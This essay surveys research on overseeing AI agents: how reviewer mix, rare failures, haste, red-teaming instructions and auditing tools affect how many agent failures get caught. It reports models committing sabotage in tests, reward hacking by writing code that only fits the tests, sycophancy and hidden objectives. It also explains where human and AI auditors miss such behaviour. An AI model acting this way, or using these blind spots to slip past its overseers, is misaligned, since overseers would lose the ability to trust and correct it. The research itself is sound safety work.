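Suppose half of an agent's failures are coding mistakes and half are false claims in its reports. Ines, a programmer, catches 70% of the coding mistakes and 10% of the false claims. Omar, a former fact-checker, catches 10% of the coding mistakes and 70% of the false claims. Each catches 40% of all failures.

| Pair | Coding mistakes caught | False claims caught | All failures caught |
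|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers like Ines | 91% | 19% | 55% |
| Ines and Omar | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Ines and a weaker fact-checker (5% and 50%) | 72% | 55% | 63% |

The weaker fact-checker catches only about 28% of failures alone, but still adds more to Ines's work than a second person with Ines's skills would. An employer who hires the two highest scorers on a single test could end up with the worst of these pairs.

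More reviewers also produce more false alarms. The experts in the *EduPanel* study caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the sound scores. If five such experts judged every score independently, the team's results would depend on how many of them had to agree:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Errors caught | Sound scores flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One expert working alone | 44% | 10% |
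| At least one of five | 94% | 41% |
| At least two of five | 73% | 8% |
| At least three of five | 39% | 1% |

Requiring two of the five to agree beats a single expert on both counts. But real experts aren't fully independent. All 12 missed the mistake about DNA replication in one video, and a thirteenth person with the same gap in their knowledge of biology wouldn't have helped. Reviewers also lose some independence when they discuss the work before judging it.

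### Rare failures

Failures can be rare even in tests that encourage them. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind put its Gemini models in 17 kinds of simulated situations that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Someone reading those runs in random order would see roughly 30 to 50 runs without misbehavior for every run with it.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that people mainly become less willing to report a target, which is a change in their criterion rather than their sensitivity. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback made people more willing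 to report rare targets again.

Reading a transcript is very different from scanning a picture, but the coding experiment offers a weak parallel. Participants fixed far more silent failures when these came directly after a visible failure than when a correct task came in between.

An employer could plant failures in overseers' everyday work, as airports do with security screeners. This should make overseers more willing to raise alarms, including some false ones. It probably won't help someone who reads a flawed transcript carefully and sees nothing wrong.

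### Haste and fatigue

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," and others also said they prioritized finishing the task when time was short. Another said they stopped checking closely once the AI had done well for a while. These are self-reports, and the interviews didn't measure how many failures anyone missed.

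Time pressure should reduce the detection of silent failures most. Suppose again that a visible failure takes 10 minutes to find on average and a silent one takes an hour. Cutting the time per item from 20 minutes to 10 lowers the catch rate from 86% to 63% for visible failures, a loss of about a quarter, and from 28% to 15% for silent ones, a loss of nearly half. A manager who tracked mostly visible failures would underestimate the effect of cutting the time.

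The classic evidence on fatigue comes from the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half hour. Watching an AI agent run all afternoon is a similar task.

In the coding experiment, physical signs of arousal declined gradually during the session, but participants caught more silent failures in the second round than in the first. Practice or feedback evidently outweighed any tiredness over six short tasks, but that may not be true over a full working day.

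### How instructions frame the search

Instructions affect what people look for. In an experiment by Braz and colleagues, code reviewers were far more likely to find security problems when simply asked to look for them.

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. They found that the instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some let red teamers decide what was harmful, while others defined each category of harm.

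The researchers then took the instructions given to human red teamers in five real exercises and rewrote them to target different harms, either broadly or narrowly. This gave 45 sets of instructions. An AI red teamer followed each set against five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

| Feature of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
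| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Broad target / narrower / very specific | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The best level of detail in the instructions depended on the type of harm. Very specific instructions worked best for psychological harm. For physical harm, naming a particular danger seemed to trigger refusals in the most heavily guarded model, where the success rate fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to 5.3% with very specific ones.

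Changing the type of harm in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under test. A low success rate can therefore reflect the instructions almost as much as the model. If testers are told to look only for physical harm and find little, we learn almost nothing about whether the model manipulates lonely users.

No people took part in the simulations, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to human red teamers. Despite the 22,500 attacks, the evidence on examples and definitions is also limited, because it comes from comparing which of the five original exercises included them and which didn't. Some other difference between the exercises could explain the gap.

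### AI auditors that can replay the game

In 2025, Anthropic built three AI agents to do parts of an auditor's job. One reason was that auditing games are hard to run with people. Human auditors vary in skill, there are too few experts to get statistically meaningful results, and nobody can play a game again after learning the answer. An AI agent can start the same game from the same point as many times as researchers like.

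The first agent investigated a model with a hidden objective, the same model that human teams had audited in the study by Marks and colleagues. It found the objective in 13% of runs and often fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many of these agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

If the runs were independent, four of them would already have a 43% chance of including at least one success. Pooling many agents therefore seems to have helped less than the Nielsen–Landauer formula predicts. Copies of one agent probably share blind spots, and the person or AI combining the findings still has to recognize the right one.

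The second agent wrote tests for a named behavior, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models that had the behavior from models that didn't. The third held hundreds of conversations with a model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviors by producing many suspicious transcripts, which a person then had to read.

Anthropic developed and tested the investigating agent on the same game, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model. The agents also failed in ways that people usually don't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps them may not help a human auditor to the same extent.

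### Having a tool and using it well

*AuditBench*, released in February 2026, let researchers compare auditing tools on many models. Sheshadri and colleagues ran an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the investigator had | Runs that found the hidden behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three other ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
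| The same three, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool meant to push the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

One of the three prompting methods gave the model raw text to continue. This often revealed hidden behavior when the second AI supplied the prompts, but was almost useless when the investigator supplied them. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this difference between what a tool can reveal and what an investigator finds with it, and they suggest three reasons for it.

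An investigator may barely use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation, it never tried it.

Tools can also distract investigators. Those who read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to explore ideas taken from Petri. The honesty tool often made models report faults they didn't have, which led investigators to follow false leads.

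Finally, an investigator may see the evidence and not understand what it means. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A tool for examining the model's internal activity pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

These results are for a fairly small AI model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as investigators improve. But people in the auditing games also overlooked or discounted evidence that pointed to the answer.

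Despite its poor average, Petri can still help a team by revealing behavior that investigators using chat alone often miss. Investigators with Petri's transcripts discovered one model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 of 64 for chat alone. Petri did worse on a model that withheld information to protect animals, with 37 discoveries compared with 60 for chat alone. If runs were independent, replacing one of two chat investigators with one who had Petri would raise the chance of finding the deference from 46% to 74%, and lower the chance of finding the concern for animals only from nearly 100% to 97%.

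How much a tool helped also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With the hardest type of model to audit, no tool beat chat by more than about two percentage points. An auditor who had learned to rely on a tool with easier models would have no warning that it had stopped helping.

### What the auditor reads first

Someone has to set up an automated audit, and small choices in the setup can change the result. In October 2026, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues used Petri to test coding agents (*Audit tools of the trade*). In Petri, one AI model, the auditor, invents a situation to tempt the model under test, and other AI models score that model's behavior, on a scale of 1 to 10 in this study. The researchers varied the background material they gave the auditor.

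One behavior tested was reward hacking, in which an agent given an impossible coding task uses a workaround to appear to succeed. When the auditor had a real codebase to use, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and tested model, and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another. The other two pairings scored close to the minimum with or without the codebase.

Transcripts of the tested model's earlier behavior raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase remained when the researchers supplied only the summary of the research paper behind those transcripts. The auditor had apparently picked up the idea of an impossible task, which it could have used against any model, rather than learned the tested model's weaknesses.

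Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests, and the effect of the transcripts disappeared when the researchers described reward hacking differently. A higher score isn't always more accurate, because an auditor can invent a situation so tempting that the result is a poor guide to ordinary use. To interpret a score of 1.7, a reader needs to know what the auditor had read.

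### People working with AI auditors

Tools can also make a large difference to people. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) gave eight people an hour each to review an AI-written research paper into which the researchers had inserted errors. The four reviewers who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The other four, who also had an AI auditor and the full research records, found an average of 3.50.

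Each group had four people, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The second group also had more evidence, so the records may have helped it as much as the AI did. In a separate test, an AI auditor checked 50 claims, half of which the researchers had falsified. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of its alarms that were right, was 0.97 out of 1 with the records and 0.27 without them. The auditor did worse with records from two other systems, in which the relevant evidence was often scattered or hard to find.

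In a larger study, *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), AI assistance helped some people much more than others. The 71 participants tried to provoke failures in an AI model, with and without assistance. Assistance raised the average success rate of their attempts from 4.0% to 14.2%, but 35 participants had no success in either condition. For the other 36, the average rose from about 8% to 28%, so the gap between the two groups grew. Some of the 35 may only have been unlucky, since most attempts failed even with assistance.

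In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (November 2026), Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues counted who caught errors during real work. One scientist directed a team of AI agents through three sets of experiments at an X-ray facility. The agents ran the instruments, analyzed the data and chose where to measure next. Afterward, AI models went through the messages and identified 392 errors that someone had corrected.

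The scientist was the first to catch 57 of the errors, or 15%. The lead agent caught 176 and the specialist agents 159. If we leave out errors that participants caught in their own work, the scientist's share rises to 21%.

The scientist wasn't necessarily only a fifth as useful, because the count treats a misread status message and a flaw that spoils the measurements as equal, and it leaves out every error that nobody caught. The scientist also tended to notice different things. At one point, the lead agent confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was set to 0.01 mm, but the scientist looked at a plot and saw that the points were still 0.05 mm apart. The setting had no effect, and an agent then fixed the code.

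*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a more balanced comparison, in which a person and an AI agent each audited 340 statistical claims and agreed on 86% of them. A third check of the disagreements found that both had made mistakes, so each had caught something the other had missed.

The latest comparison is *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November 2026). The human auditors received two audits by Claude Opus 4.8, could use other models and run experiments, and got feedback after each assignment. The AI auditors were nine models that each examined 22 records in two ways. They could neither run experiments nor learn from feedback, but the strongest of them were newer than any model the people could use. Because the two groups worked under different conditions, a difference in their scores doesn't show whether people or AI models are better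 auditors.

### Better systems or better people?

The case for investing in systems is that they can produce much larger improvements than researchers have shown from selecting or training overseers of AI. With good records and an AI auditor, reviewers found between three and four inserted errors, up from almost none. An employer can also give the same records to everyone, while a gifted auditor can work on only one model at a time.

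The case for skill is that somebody still has to choose what to read and what to believe. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an improved interface, and it didn't help people catch more wrong answers. In the sabotage game described by Treutlein and colleagues, a person had to read the transcripts to find what the automated report had missed. In the study of 71 auditors, people with the same assistance got very different results.

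On present evidence, an employer whose overseers lack proper records or search tools should probably provide those before looking for exceptional people. But there is little sign that tools make overseers equally good at finding failures. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people with and without a tool, on enough failures to measure each person's skill, and see whether the tool narrows the differences between them.

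Tools can also weaken a team by leading its members to search in the same way. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found seven of ten planted behaviors. If every auditor reads only that agent's transcripts, the team can find at most seven, no matter how many members it has or how skilled they are. An auditor who worked without the agent and had a 30% chance of finding each of the other three would add nearly one more on average.
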